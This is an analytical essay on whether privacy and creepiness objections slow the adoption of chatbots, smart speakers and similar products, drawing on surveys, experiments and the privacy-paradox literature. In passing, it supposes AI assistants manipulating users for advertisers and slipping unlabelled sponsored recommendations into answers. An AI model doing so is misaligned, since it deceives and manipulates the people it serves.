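# Do privacy and creepiness objections slow the adoption of AI products?

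## How an objection could slow a product

Chatbots, smart speakers, camera glasses and other consumer products that use artificial intelligence (AI) collect information about their users and often about people nearby. The newest assistants collect more than older software did. According to *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), a report from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, they increasingly access email, calendars, browsers and financial services, and they keep information from one session to the next. Many people say that such products invade their privacy or feel creepy, and many of them use the products anyway. Whether these objections change what people buy or what companies sell is an empirical question, and many policy arguments depend on the answer.

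Some people expect consumers to keep invasive products in check without any new law. The business writer Larry Downes granted in 2012 that people find targeted marketing "creepy" but still wanted to "give the market the first shot", according to a summary by IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals. Thierer (2013), in *The Pursuit of Privacy*, argued that top-down privacy rules would probably fail, as anti-spam law had, and that privacy-sensitive consumers should take some responsibility for protecting themselves, helped by education and tools such as private browsing. In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025), head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, gave his own view that individuals and families understand better than government which products suit them, and that competition itself protects consumers.

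AI companies make the argument about themselves too. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) treats such moves as signs of a future in which AI companies profit from manipulating their users for advertisers. OpenAI's rival Anthropic mocked the plan in commercials. In one, a woman asks a friend for advice on starting a business, and the advice turns into a pitch for payday loans (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a post that the company would never run ads like that: "We are not stupid, and we know our users would reject that" (Fortune, 2026).

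ITIF also warns against strict rules, but bases its warning on a nearly opposite prediction. It argues that resistance to new data-intensive technology fades once the benefits become clear, and that consumers' behaviour in the market contradicts what they tell pollsters. A person can hold both views by supposing that users get used to personalisation but never to manipulation, though that claim needs its own evidence.

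Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute doesn't expect the market to correct itself on privacy or the other harms he lists in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The law scholars Bamberger and Corren (2026) criticise regulators for reducing privacy to consent and consumer choice, when they think it should mean freedom from surveillance. On their view, a product that everybody buys could still violate privacy. Adoption figures can therefore show whether consumers slow a product's spread, but not whether the product is acceptable.

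Three terms need fixing before the evidence can say much:

- Adoption means buying a product or starting to use it.
- Privacy concern is a person's stated worry about who collects, sees or uses information about them.
- Creepiness is unease at a person or product whose intentions or abilities are unclear and might be threatening. It can arise where no data changes hands at all.

Concern also differs from perceived risk, though Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Trade-Off* that many researchers blur the two. Perceived risk is the loss someone expects, such as identity theft. Concern is uncertainty about what will happen to the information, and a person can be very concerned without having a particular loss in mind.

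### Four outcomes that look alike

People who say that objections "slow" a product may mean any of four things.

The simplest effect of an objection is that some people who would have bought the product never do. An objection could also delay adoption, so that people still buy the product, but perhaps two years later. A pollster who reaches them before then can't tell them from people who will never buy it.

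An objection can also remove a feature without changing adoption, because users turn it off or the company drops it. This won't appear in sales figures, although it may matter more than sales to someone worried about invasive AI. Objectors may also move to another supplier of the same kind of product, in which case the first supplier loses a customer but overall adoption stays the same.

ITIF's favourite precedent shows how hard it can be to tell these outcomes apart. In the 2000s, activists protested against shops that tried out RFID tags, small radio chips that identify an object at short range. They called the tags "spy chips" and warned of covert tracking. The technology is now used in contactless cards, hotel keys and toll systems, and ITIF concludes that resistance faded as people saw the benefits. On that reading, the objections delayed adoption or had no effect. But ITIF also points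 out that most of the uses that spread are not the ones the activists feared, so this could also be a case of a technology going ahead without its most invasive feature. To decide between these readings, we would need to know why shops did not go on to track people through the tags in their purchases, which ITIF does not explain.

When an assistant with a privacy-friendly image grows, one shouldn't assume that its new users left a rival. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* draws on worldwide app-store data for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Big launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants were taking users from one another. Even when users do switch, this pushes companies to protect privacy only if some rival makes its money without surveillance. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking argues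 that when companies make money from surveillance, competition rewards those that profile and manipulate users best, and more rivals can make privacy worse.

### The privacy calculus

The standard model in this research is the privacy calculus. Laufer and Wolfe proposed it in 1977 for disclosure offline, and Dinev and Hart gave it the form that most later studies of online behaviour use. A person reveals information when the expected benefits exceed the perceived costs. To turn this into a model of buying a product, one has to add the price, and also the disapproval of other people, which matters for anything worn or used in company. A person then adopts when

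*B* − *P* − *C* − *S* > 0

where *B* is the benefit the person expects, *P* the price, *C* the perceived privacy cost and *S* the cost of social disapproval, all in the same units. Creepiness goes into *C* when the buyer feels it and into *S* when the people around the buyer do.

An objection changes adoption only when it is pivotal, meaning that the person would have adopted the product without it. Let *V* be the product's value to that person with privacy left out, so that *V* = *B* − *P* − *S*. The privacy objection is pivotal when *V* is above zero and no larger than *C*. Suppose a device is worth $100 to someone, costs $60, and brings $10 worth of disapproval, so *V* is $30. If the loss of privacy bothers this person as much as losing $20 would (*C* = $20), they buy the device and sincerely complain about it. If *C* is $40, they don't buy it, but they would buy a version private enough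 to bring *C* below $30. For someone else, the device is worth only $50, so *V* is minus $20 and they wouldn't buy it at any level of privacy. We therefore can't predict much from the strength of a worry unless we also know how much the person wanted the product.

The effects of pivotal objections also can't simply be added together. Suppose a product's benefit to a customer exceeds its price by $20, but privacy concerns and disapproval each reduce that benefit by $15. The customer would buy if either objection were removed, so both are pivotal, and an analyst who adds the two effects counts the same customer twice. If each objection reduces the benefit by $25 instead, neither is pivotal alone, because the customer would buy only if both were removed.

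It is doubtful how closely real people follow this calculation. Peng and colleagues reviewed 119 studies that used the model and found that in 24 of them the privacy cost had no statistically significant relation to disclosure. Critics have long argued that people lack the information to weigh this cost and use rules of thumb instead. Most of the evidence also concerns what people say they would do: 71 of the studies measured intention or willingness to disclose, and only 32 measured disclosure itself. This is a weakness because of the gap between stated worry and behaviour that researchers call the privacy paradox. The inequality is still useful for keeping track of what a claim involves, since anyone who claims that an objection held a product back has to say which term it acted on and for how many people that term was large enough.

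### Why "60% cite privacy" can mean 10 points

In an invented example, a pollster asks 100 people why they don't own a smart speaker and lets them give several reasons. Sixty mention privacy, but 45 of those also say they have no use for a speaker. Better privacy would not persuade those 45 to buy one, so the objection might be decisive for the other 15.

Suppose that 65% of the population are non-owners. If removing the objection won over 15% of them, ownership would rise by about 10 percentage points, from 35% to roughly 45%. Taking the headline figure of 60% at face value would give a rise of 39 points, about four times as large. A 10-point rise would still matter to a manufacturer, but even that estimate may be too high, since some of the 15% may also be put off by the price.

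Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that a third of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, in the three months before the 2025 survey. Asked for their main reason for not using it, 64% of non-users said they felt no need, 14% didn't know how, 9% hadn't heard of such tools, and 7% cited privacy and security. That 7% of non-users is under 5% of all people in that age group.

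Spain's statistics office, INE, got a far higher figure in the same year. In its *Survey on Equipment and Use of Information and Communication Technologies* (2025), 43.8% of Spanish non-users cited concern about privacy, security or protection. The planned sample was 26,862 homes, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the answers sum to more than 200%, so people could evidently give several reasons, and 67.1% said they had no need. Spaniards may worry more than other Europeans. Even so, the bank ING's *AI monthly* found that "no need" was the top reason in every eurozone country, including Spain, in the 2025 EU survey.

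The Spanish percentages give little more than an upper limit on the size of the pivotal group. If 67.1% of non-users saw no need, at most 32.9% can have cited privacy without also seeing no need. The true share could be as low as zero, because everyone who cited privacy may also have ticked "no need".

The Eurostat question doesn't isolate pivotal objections either. Privacy may be a person's main reason even though the price or the effort would have stopped them anyway. The answer "no need" can also hide a pivotal privacy objection. Someone who would happily ask a chatbot about a medical worry, but would never trust a company with it, may truthfully report having no use for chatbots, and the pollster would count them as uninterested. The split of 45 and 15 in my invented example has the same weakness.

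### Four routes, and what would count as evidence

Measuring an objection's effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had raised it. Mufarrige asks regulators to judge their own actions this way, by their benefits "as compared to the but-for world", and the same test suits claims about consumers. ITIF cites the sustained adoption of personalised tools as a sign that benefits outweigh privacy worries. That is probably right for the people who adopted them, but it isn't evidence about those who stayed away. A company that sold 50 million devices amid loud complaints might have sold 60 million without them, and a device that failed amid the same complaints might have failed anyway.

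An objection can slow a product at the point of purchase by leading people not to buy it or sign up. The best evidence comes from randomly assigning people offers that differ only in their privacy terms. The next best comes from tracking a product's sales after a scandal and comparing them with sales of a similar product that had none. Slow uptake alone doesn't show that people objected, because the product may not have been available to them. ITIF notes that companies have delayed or limited some AI features in Europe because of legal uncertainty.

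A user can keep a product and turn off the feature they dislike. To measure this kind of refusal, researchers need records of what users did with the setting, and they need to know whether the feature was on or off by default. People with identical worries may end up with very different settings depending on the default. Researchers also need to check what the company still collects after a user has refused. Academic work on the privacy calculus offers limited help. Peng and colleagues found only seven studies that looked at protective behaviour such as changing settings or giving false information.

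Bystanders, the people whom someone else's device records or analyses, may object to the device, but they don't decide whether to buy or use it. Their displeasure affects adoption only if it influences the owner or a would-be buyer, through *S* in the inequality. A poll showing that people hate being filmed by strangers' glasses is evidence of displeasure, but not of its effect on adoption. Evidence of that effect would be a finding that owners leave the glasses at home, or would-be buyers decide against them, more often where disapproval is stronger. None of the 119 studies in the review applied the calculus to information that one person reveals about another.

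Public outcry can slow a product by putting pressure on the company that makes it. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, recommends "public and media pressure" along with social norms as alternatives to top-down privacy law, so some people are counting on outcry as a policy tool. Unlike the other routes, this one hardly depends on the number of pivotal customers. A few thousand angry people can lead a company to withdraw a feature from everyone, including the millions who didn't mind it. To show that outcry caused the withdrawal, one needs a dated sequence of events, some reason to rule out weak sales, technical trouble or a regulator's threat, and a check on whether the feature later returned under another name.

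A company may also drop an idea because it expects an outcry. Altman claims this kind of restraint in his remark about what users would reject. If he is right, the effect won't appear in sales figures, because the product was never made. But a company without such restraint could say the same thing, and outsiders could tell the difference only by watching how its ads later changed.

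## What makes a product feel creepy, and whether the feeling fades

People can usually say what a privacy concern is about: a company, a kind of information, something the company might do with it. Creepiness is vaguer, and psychologists were slow to study it. McAndrew and Koehnke (2016) described their paper, *On the nature of creepiness*, as the first empirical study of the subject. They think people feel creeped out when they can't tell whether there is anything to fear, or what kind of threat it might be. A mugger with a gun is terrifying but not creepy, because the victim knows what the danger is. A stranger who stands too close and laughs at odd moments may be harmless, and running away would be rude, so the other person stays put, uneasy and watchful. On this account, the feeling is a useful alarm because tensing at a noise in a dark alley does little harm if it was a cat, while ignoring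 an attacker could do a great deal.

McAndrew and Koehnke asked 1,341 volunteers to imagine a trusted friend had just met someone "creepy", and rate from 1 to 5 how likely that person was to have shown each of 44 behaviours and features. Watching the friend before approaching scored 4.55, asking to take the friend's picture 4.11, and asking for personal details about the friend's family 4.09. The volunteers agreed strongly (4.33) that they can't predict what a creepy person will do and find this uncomfortable, but they tended not to think creepy people have bad intentions (2.74).

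This fits the theory but is a weak test of it. The volunteers came to the survey through Facebook, campus emails or friends, and most were women, many of them young. McAndrew and Koehnke did not vary how ambiguous a threat was to see whether creepiness rose with it. Their study was also about people, and they left open whether things can be creepy too. Still, many consumer devices also watch people, take pictures and ask for personal details.

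Finding a product creepy is different from judging that it puts personal data at risk. Someone who learns that a shop has leaked their card number faces plenty of risk but little ambiguity, because they know what a thief could do with the number and can cancel the card. Irina Shklovski, who helped develop a creepiness score for apps, says that users may feel discomfort even when a technical safeguard protects their data from misuse (University of Copenhagen, 2022). Her team describes a creepy app as one that crosses the user's boundaries unexpectedly and leaves the threat unclear.

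Creepiness and privacy concern overlap. Langer (2018) reports a questionnaire on creepy situations, developed over four studies with 882 Americans and Germans. Creepiness was associated with more privacy concern and a weaker sense that the situation was transparent or controllable. If the theory is right, though, a company could encrypt all its customers' data and still unsettle them, or reassure them with a good explanation while continuing to collect their data.

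### What sets the feeling off

An unexpected guess about someone can make a product feel creepy. In a widely reported case, the American retailer Target sent pregnancy coupons to a teenager based on her purchases, correctly guessing that she was pregnant before her family knew. People also react badly when information turns up outside the setting where they shared it. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, each setting has norms about where information may go, and people feel invaded when those norms are broken, even if the information was never secret.

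In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John asked 149 people how acceptable it would be for Facebook to show them ads based on each of 30 uses of their personal data. On a seven-point scale, people gave 4.08 to using traits they had stated themselves and 3.11 to using traits the company had inferred. They gave 4.58 to using their activity on the same website and 3.05 to using their activity on other websites. Kim and colleagues attribute these differences to ordinary social norms about personal information. A woman may tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight and still mind if one of them tells the other. She would also mind if a friend guessed it aloud. The ratings measure what people find acceptable rather than what they find creepy, but the objections are the same.

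A product can also feel creepy when its sensing is invisible to the user. A smart speaker listens constantly for commands, and its owner can't easily tell when it is recording. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* cites earlier research in which most people could not name a specific privacy concern about voice assistants, and those who could were often unsure when the device was listening. This uncertainty resembles the ambiguity that McAndrew and Koehnke associate with creepiness.

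Human likeness can also unsettle people. *Creepy Assistant* (Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which users disliked assistants that whispered or corrected themselves mid-conversation. The children in Yip (2019) named mimicry, deception, unpredictability, lack of control and an ominous appearance as signs of a creepy technology, and a privacy law would address few of these.

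Researchers have tried to turn such lists into scales. *Creepy Technology* (Woźniak and colleagues, 2021) presents an eight-question scale that measures implied malice, unpredictability, and a sense that the device is out of place. Phinnemore and colleagues worked on a scale for voice assistants. They collected 381 passages on creepiness from 167 papers, wrote candidate questions, consulted four experts, and cut 88 candidates to seven. The seven questions cover control, privacy, the assistant's behaviour, and its value to the user.

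Because the creepiness score includes value, it is harder to use in studies of adoption. An assistant could score as creepy partly because it seems useless, which would put people off buying it even if it didn't make them uneasy. A correlation between the score and refusal to buy would then be weak evidence that unease was the deciding reason.

### Ads that say how they found you

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the reaction changes how people respond to an ad. They had 449 people browse a list of films, either inside a survey or on a separate web page, and then showed everyone an ad for the same invented online bookshop. One group saw a message beside the ad saying that the ad was based on their clicks within the survey site. Another group saw a message saying that the ad was based on their clicks on a third-party website. A comparison group saw no message.

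People rated their interest in visiting the shop and buying from it on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.87 with no message, 3.56 with the same-site message and 2.83 with the third-party message. Interest was more than a quarter lower with the third-party message than with no message, but the difference between the same-site message and no message could easily be chance. A similar experiment, with 348 people and an invented art gallery, compared ads that mentioned information people had stated with ads that mentioned information the company had inferred. Interest was 2.96 with no message, 3.10 with stated information and 2.52 with inferred information.

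In the bookshop experiment, it was learning about the tracking that put people off. Half of the comparison group had also browsed on the outside page, just like the people who read about third-party tracking, but nobody had drawn their attention to it. The reaction can't be explained by the message making the ad seem badly aimed, because people in a separate pretest expected both kinds of ad to suit them about equally well.

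These are ratings on a scale, though, and an intention to visit an invented bookshop is weak evidence of what real shoppers would do. Kim and colleagues also ran field experiments on two real loyalty-programme websites, retitling a box of recommended products. With 9,079 users on the first site, "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" raised the average propensity to click from 0.09 to 0.10, compared with plain "Recommended". With 1,862 users on the second, a title saying that the recommendations came from what users had shared raised it from 0.08 to 0.12 but did not raise spending. Both titles disclosed practices that people accept. The researchers did not test an unwelcome disclosure on real shoppers, so the experiments don't show how much one would reduce clicks or sales.

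*Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (Tucker, 2010) uses data on real ad clicks. In the spring of 2010, a charity that pays for girls' schooling in East Africa advertised to 1.2 million Facebook users. It picked people by the celebrities they liked or the college they had attended, then randomised the wording of the ads. Some people saw an ad that named the celebrity or college. Others, picked in the same way, saw a generic ad that didn't reveal how they had been picked.

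Halfway through, in late May, Facebook gave in to heavy criticism of its privacy settings. It replaced a maze of more than 170 options with one simple control, let users hide their friends and connections, and made it easier to shut out third-party apps. It did not change what advertisers could do with user data. This let Tucker estimate the effect of the new controls as

(*P*after − *P*before) − (*G*after − *G*before)

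where *P* is the click rate of the personalised ads and *G* that of the generic ones. Subtracting the generic ads' change removes anything that affected all ads alike, such as a general change of mood about Facebook.

Clicks on personalised ads roughly doubled, from 0.023% to 0.047% of showings. The increase was greatest for ads that mentioned something unusual about the user. It was slightly above average for the median campaign, which had a potential audience of 7,560 people. By Tucker's rough extrapolation, it disappeared for audiences above 372,000. That makes sense if the unease came from feeling singled out, since an ad that mentions Oprah Winfrey could be meant for almost anyone. The version published in 2014 adds that the increase was also larger in groups that used opt-out privacy settings more.

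Facebook's change was a single, non-randomised event, and the test produced only 1,995 clicks. Tucker found no similar jump in an earlier ten-day window, which supports the result. But bad press about Facebook's privacy had been intense until the change, and the new settings were well received, so calmer news could account for part of the effect. Tucker also couldn't see whether the people who clicked had changed their settings.

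After Facebook gave users more say over who could see their profiles, they became more likely to click on ads that made obvious use of their data, even though the ads used it exactly as before. The click rate on generic ads, which relied on the same information, hardly changed throughout. These results are odd if one thinks of users as guarding their data. Users apparently objected to the use of their data when an ad made it obvious, and objected less when they felt more in control.

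Explanations can have a similar effect. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2022), a survey of 1,314 voice assistant users, found that explaining how an assistant handled privacy relieved users' privacy concerns. Such an explanation may be true and the relief justified, but a company can lower *C*, the perceived privacy cost, by collecting less data, explaining its practices better, or keeping the collection out of sight, and the last is often the cheapest. Kim and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 20% of consumers realised that an ordinary web browser shares information such as their browsing history. Users would similarly be unlikely to notice if a chatbot worked a sponsored recommendation into an answer without a label. If creepiness does restrain companies, it therefore has less effect on those that keep such practices hidden.

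### The News Feed protest

In September 2006 Facebook, then mainly a network for students, introduced News Feed, a running list on each user's home page of what their friends had just done, such as posting photos, adding friends or ending a relationship. Friends could already see most of this by visiting one another's profiles, but now they didn't have to look for it. Within days hundreds of thousands of users had joined protest groups on Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, apologised and added controls over what appeared in the feed, but he didn't remove it. People kept joining Facebook, and according to Tucker its worldwide membership passed 500 million in July 2010.

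We can't tell from the growth figures whether the protesters got used to the feed. Facebook opened to the general public in the same month as the protest, so nearly all of those 500 million people had never known the site without a feed. Some protesters may have got used to it, some may have used the new controls, and others may have gone on disliking the feed but stayed because their friends were there.

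Objections continued as Facebook grew. In December 2009 ten privacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, partly because Facebook had made users' friend lists public. Facebook's American audience that month was 111.9 million, about twice its size a year earlier.

Habituation in the strict sense means that the reaction itself weakens with exposure. A company's usage figures would look much the same if people had instead learned that the product was safe, which should end the creepiness under McAndrew and Koehnke's theory because it removes the ambiguity. They would also look the same if people had given up on privacy. One participant in the focus groups for *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* felt watched and listened to everywhere and didn't know how to prevent it: "It just doesn't seem like there is a lot of privacy anymore."

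Users may also seem calm because the people who were worried never started using the product. In those focus groups, non-users scored 3.32 out of 5 on concern about voice assistants and users scored 2.75, although the two groups didn't differ in their general concern about privacy. Because the groups were compared at only one point in time, the difference doesn't show whether owning a voice assistant made people less concerned or whether less concerned people were more likely to get one.

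The feeling can also last while its effect on behaviour shrinks. In *Still Creepy After All These Years*, Seberger, Shklovski and colleagues (2022) gave 751 people versions of a story about a music-recognition app, varying how it invaded privacy and whether the user had any control. People who felt more discomfort were less inclined to keep using the app. But when the app's vaguely described data practices matched what they expected of a typical app, discomfort apparently wasn't enough to put them off. The researchers conclude that discomfort has become a normal part of using apps, though they asked each person about an imaginary app only once, so they can't show a change over time. The distinction still matters for adoption, because a survey could find as much unease about a product as before even if that unease no longer affects sales.

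To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first encounter with a product through months of use, and keep tracking those who quit. None of the studies above did this. Woźniak's and Phinnemore's teams designed their scales for first impressions. Phinnemore's team also checked whether scores held steady when people answered again, but that tests the questionnaire rather than the effect of living with an assistant. Tucker's data cover five weeks and count clicks without following individuals. The common claim that people get used to creepy products is plausible, but these studies don't test it.

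### What fading fears would prove

Many people in the policy debate treat the fading as a fact and argue about what it means. ITIF's *Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), by Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn, expands on the think tank's claim that resistance fades. In their account, privacy advocates make inflated claims about a new technology, the press spreads them to the public and politicians, and alarm builds, then dies down when the worst predictions fail to come true. Castro and McQuinn conclude that politicians who legislate during the alarm will hold back useful technology because of exaggerated fears. They also think that alarmed consumers adopt good products more slowly, which is a delay in the previous section's terms.

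Part of their evidence is a count of press articles about privacy and RFID tags in two-year periods from 2000 to 2015, taken from *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015). Such a count measures editors' interest, which fades for most topics. Fears may also fade because somebody acted on them, in which case the fading doesn't show that they were unfounded. In a later statement that applies the cycle to AI, Castro says that concerns fade as courts clarify how existing laws apply. Facebook's users got their controls in 2006 because they had protested.

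In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) accept that unease about a product fades, and think this is the problem. Their "nicks" are small losses of privacy, such as those from a doorbell camera or a watch that reads the pulse, each with little immediate risk. US law mostly addresses "chops", large invasions that do obvious harm, rather than nicks. What counts as a violation also depends partly on how much privacy people reasonably expect. As people get used to each nick, they expect less privacy, so the next intrusion looks reasonable and lowers their expectations further. Finding a technology creepy doesn't stop this, because it doesn't count as a legal harm. Hartzog and colleagues therefore want rules that don't depend on expectations, including limits on product design and outright bans on some products.

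How far this process can go depends on how fast people adapt. Suppose, on an invented scale, that people object only when a new product is more than 10 points more intrusive than what they are used to. Between one product and the next, they get used to a fraction *a* of that gap. If companies add *s* points each time, the gap settles at *s*/*a*. With *a* = 0.5, companies can add 5 points at every step indefinitely without provoking an objection. With *a* = 0.1, they can add only 1 point at every step. If people never adapted (*a* = 0), companies could add only 10 points in total. Hartzog and colleagues write that "We are on track to tolerate everything". That would require people to keep adapting to every kind of intrusion, however severe.

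People once resisted cameras as a tool for snoops, and now nearly everyone carries one. Castro and McQuinn could say the fear proved groundless, while Hartzog and colleagues call the change conditioning. To decide between these readings, researchers could check whether the predicted harms happened, or describe the practice plainly to people who have lived with it for years and see whether they still mind.

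The experiments by Kim and colleagues come close to the second test. Companies had already been tracking people across websites for many years, but participants still disapproved of the practice and lost interest in a product when an ad mentioned the tracking. That counts against the idea that they had examined the practice and found it harmless, or had come to tolerate it. It seems more likely that they had stopped noticing it. If so, the objection could return whenever something reminds them of the tracking.

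## Stated worry and actual choices: the privacy paradox

In the experiments by Kim, Barasz and John, people became less interested in a product when they learned about tracking they disapproved of. Many older studies found that people's actions didn't match their opinions in this way. Kokolakis's review *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015) traces the term "privacy paradox" to Brown in 2001 and to Norberg, Horne and Horne in 2007. Brown found that people would let online retailers track them for financial gain. Norberg, Horne and Horne tested the mismatch more directly by comparing what people said they would disclose with what they then disclosed, and found that the two differed. This result is harder to explain away than a gap between general worry and behaviour, because both measures concerned the same act.

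Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for two different findings. The milder one is that people who worry about privacy still disclose a lot. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, describes an experiment in which nearly 90% of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. These results are consistent, since a worried person may still think the card is worth it. The more serious finding is that worried people disclose as much as everyone else. In several simulations of online shopping, people with high and low concern gave away the same amount of information. If that were true in general, privacy concern could hardly slow the adoption of any product.

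### Pizza, wallets and encryption at MIT

In autumn 2014 a student Bitcoin club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) raised money from alumni to offer each of the university's 4,494 undergraduates $100 in the digital currency. The organisers wanted to get Bitcoin going on campus, not to study privacy, but signing up involved several privacy decisions, and parts of the process varied at random. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) analysed the choices of the 3,108 students who signed up for a wallet, the software or account that holds the currency.

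Before choosing a wallet, students rated how much they cared whether other students, the wallet company or the government could track their transactions. Athey and colleagues used the ratings to classify each student's concern about privacy from each of the three as high or low. By this measure, 55% of students were highly concerned about privacy from the company, 42% from the government and 38% from their peers.

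The organisers asked every student to list five friends whose Bitcoin addresses they would like to know. Half the students were also offered a free pizza and asked to name three friends to share it with. Athey and colleagues counted students as protecting their friends only if every email address they gave was invalid. Among the 1,543 students who saw both questions, about 5% gave only invalid addresses in answer to the first question and 2.5% in answer to the one with the pizza. The drop was about the same whatever privacy preferences the students had stated.

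Athey and colleagues suggest that small incentives like this may explain the privacy paradox, but the pizza result only weakly supports such a broad claim. At those rates, the number of students who gave only invalid addresses fell from about 80 to about 40, while about 95% gave at least one real address even without the offer of pizza. The pizza question also asked for fewer names and gave a friendlier purpose. A student who didn't want to help map who knew whom in a Bitcoin directory might willingly name the same friends to share a pizza with them. The addresses were in MIT's online directory, so students mainly revealed who their friends were.

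Another problem is that the privacy ratings concerned the tracking of Bitcoin transactions, so there was little reason to expect them to predict who would name their friends. Even if they did, about 80 refusals, split between students with high and low ratings, could reveal only a large difference. One attitude did go with behaviour on the question without pizza: 3.9% of students who trusted retailers to provide financial services gave only invalid addresses, against 6.4% of the rest.

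The choice of wallet is a better test, because it determined who could track a student's transactions. Students saw four wallets in random order, none of which was the most private in every respect. Some worked like a bank account. The company running the wallet could see every transaction, but it pooled them so that not all appeared on Bitcoin's public ledger. Electrum, an open-source wallet, did not depend on a company and was harder for the government to track, but recorded every transaction on the public ledger under a pseudonym.

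The order of the wallets considerably affected students' choices. The table shows the share of students who picked a wallet that best protected them from each kind of observer, by whether such a wallet was listed first.

| Privacy from | A best wallet came first | No best wallet came first |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 78% | 65% |
| The wallet company | 29% | 15% |
| The government | 12% | 8% |

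Students who had said they cared a lot about a given kind of privacy were no more likely to choose the wallet that provided it, and the order swayed them as much as it swayed the others. Half the students saw a comparison of the wallets' strengths and weaknesses, including their privacy, but this did little to weaken the effect of the order.

This is much stronger evidence than the pizza result that worry can fail to affect a choice, but it has two weaknesses. If the same students tended to care about privacy from everyone, they had a reason to choose a bank-like wallet, to keep their transactions from the public, and a reason to avoid one, to keep them from the company. These effects could cancel out in the averages. The stakes were also low for most students. Only 13% were using Bitcoin regularly by February 2016, and someone who makes no transactions has little reason to care who can see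 them.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about adoption because it covers only students who had already signed up. The order of the list changed which wallet they chose. The other 1,386 undergraduates never signed up, and the experiment can't show whether privacy objections stopped any of them.

The last random variation was whether students saw a short text about encryption software that protects messages from "prying eyes". The software protected only the message in which students told the organisers their wallet address, not what they did with the currency afterwards. Yet students who saw the text seemed to take fewer precautions. Among those who didn't see it, 2.3% used a service that mixes transactions together to make them harder to trace, and the share was about one percentage point lower among those who did. Among students with bank-like wallets, the text reduced by 3.8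 percentage points the share who kept the wallet separate from their ordinary bank account. It had no clear effect on whether they gave the wallet company their phone number or home address. Athey and colleagues call these results "only suggestive", which seems right, since fewer than 40 students used a mixing service. The direction of the results fits the survey by Seymour and Such, in which an explanation was enough to relieve people's concerns, although here the reassurance was irrelevant to the risk.

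*MIS Quarterly* published the final version in 2026, with Alex Moehring as a fourth author. Its abstract presents the effects of wallet order and the encryption text as the two primary findings and doesn't mention the pizza, although the project's own summary still lists small incentives. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) conclude that "notice and choice" is unlikely to protect people. Under this common policy, companies tell consumers how they use their data and let them accept or refuse.

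### The price of privacy depends on who pays

People put very different prices on privacy depending on how they are asked. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) describes a field experiment that compared what people would accept to disclose private information with what they would pay to protect information that would otherwise be public. According to Cofone, the average amount people would accept was 5.47 times what they would pay. People usually want more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, but the typical ratio for other goods is 2.92.

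This complicates the privacy calculus, which treats *C*, the perceived privacy cost, as a single number. At a ratio of 5.47, someone who would pay $2 to keep some information private would want about $11 to reveal it. Suppose a product is worth $5 to this person after subtracting its price and any social disapproval. The same person will refuse it if they think of the information as theirs and the product as taking it away, but buy it if they assume the information is already out and privacy is a paid extra. A chatbot company that charged extra for private conversations could conclude that users hardly care about privacy, while one that tried to buy users' conversations could conclude that they care a great deal.

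An earlier survey by McDonald and Cranor found the same pattern. Most people in one group wouldn't pay a dollar to avoid ads based on their behaviour, and most in another wouldn't accept a dollar to allow them. The order of options also matters. When Acquisti and colleagues offered people a neutral choice between a $10 gift card and a less private $12 one, 73.3% chose the $12 card when it was listed first and 57.8% when it was listed second.

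Experiments with real purchases have also produced conflicting results. In one, participants chose between two otherwise identical shops, one of which asked for more sensitive information. They tended to buy from the cheaper shop even when it collected more, and had no preference when the prices were equal, so even an obvious request for sensitive data may not put people off. In another experiment, participants paid extra to buy from shops that protected their privacy when the shops' policies were easy to see. This suggests that some shoppers would pay for privacy if they could tell which product offered it.

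### Worried people do protect themselves a little more

Most of the evidence against the paradox comes from surveys. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, covering 75,269 people. Privacy concern didn't predict whether people used social networks, but concerned people were less likely to use online services or share information, and more likely to take protective measures. These relationships were mostly about as strong for what people did as for what they intended, except for sharing information, which is the behaviour most experiments on the paradox measure.

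Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, describe later work with similar findings. A 2023 meta-analysis by a different Kim and colleagues found that more concerned people both intended to protect themselves more and did so. In a study published the same year, Dienlin and colleagues surveyed the same people three times. People who were more concerned than others shared less, and people also shared less at times when they were more concerned than usual. The second result compares people with themselves, so it can't arise merely because worried people tend to be, say, older or shyer. It doesn't prove that worry caused the change, since a nasty experience online could make someone both more worried and more careful.

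Wang and colleagues ran their own survey of 1,398 American social media users in early 2023. They asked separately about privacy from other people, such as an employer or a former partner, and privacy from institutions, such as advertisers and government agencies. Then they asked how often people took precautions against each, for instance by limiting who could see a post. With age, gender, education and income held constant, a person one standard deviation more concerned than average about other people took 0.22 standard deviations more precautions against them. For institutions the figure was 0.24. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people differ from the average.)

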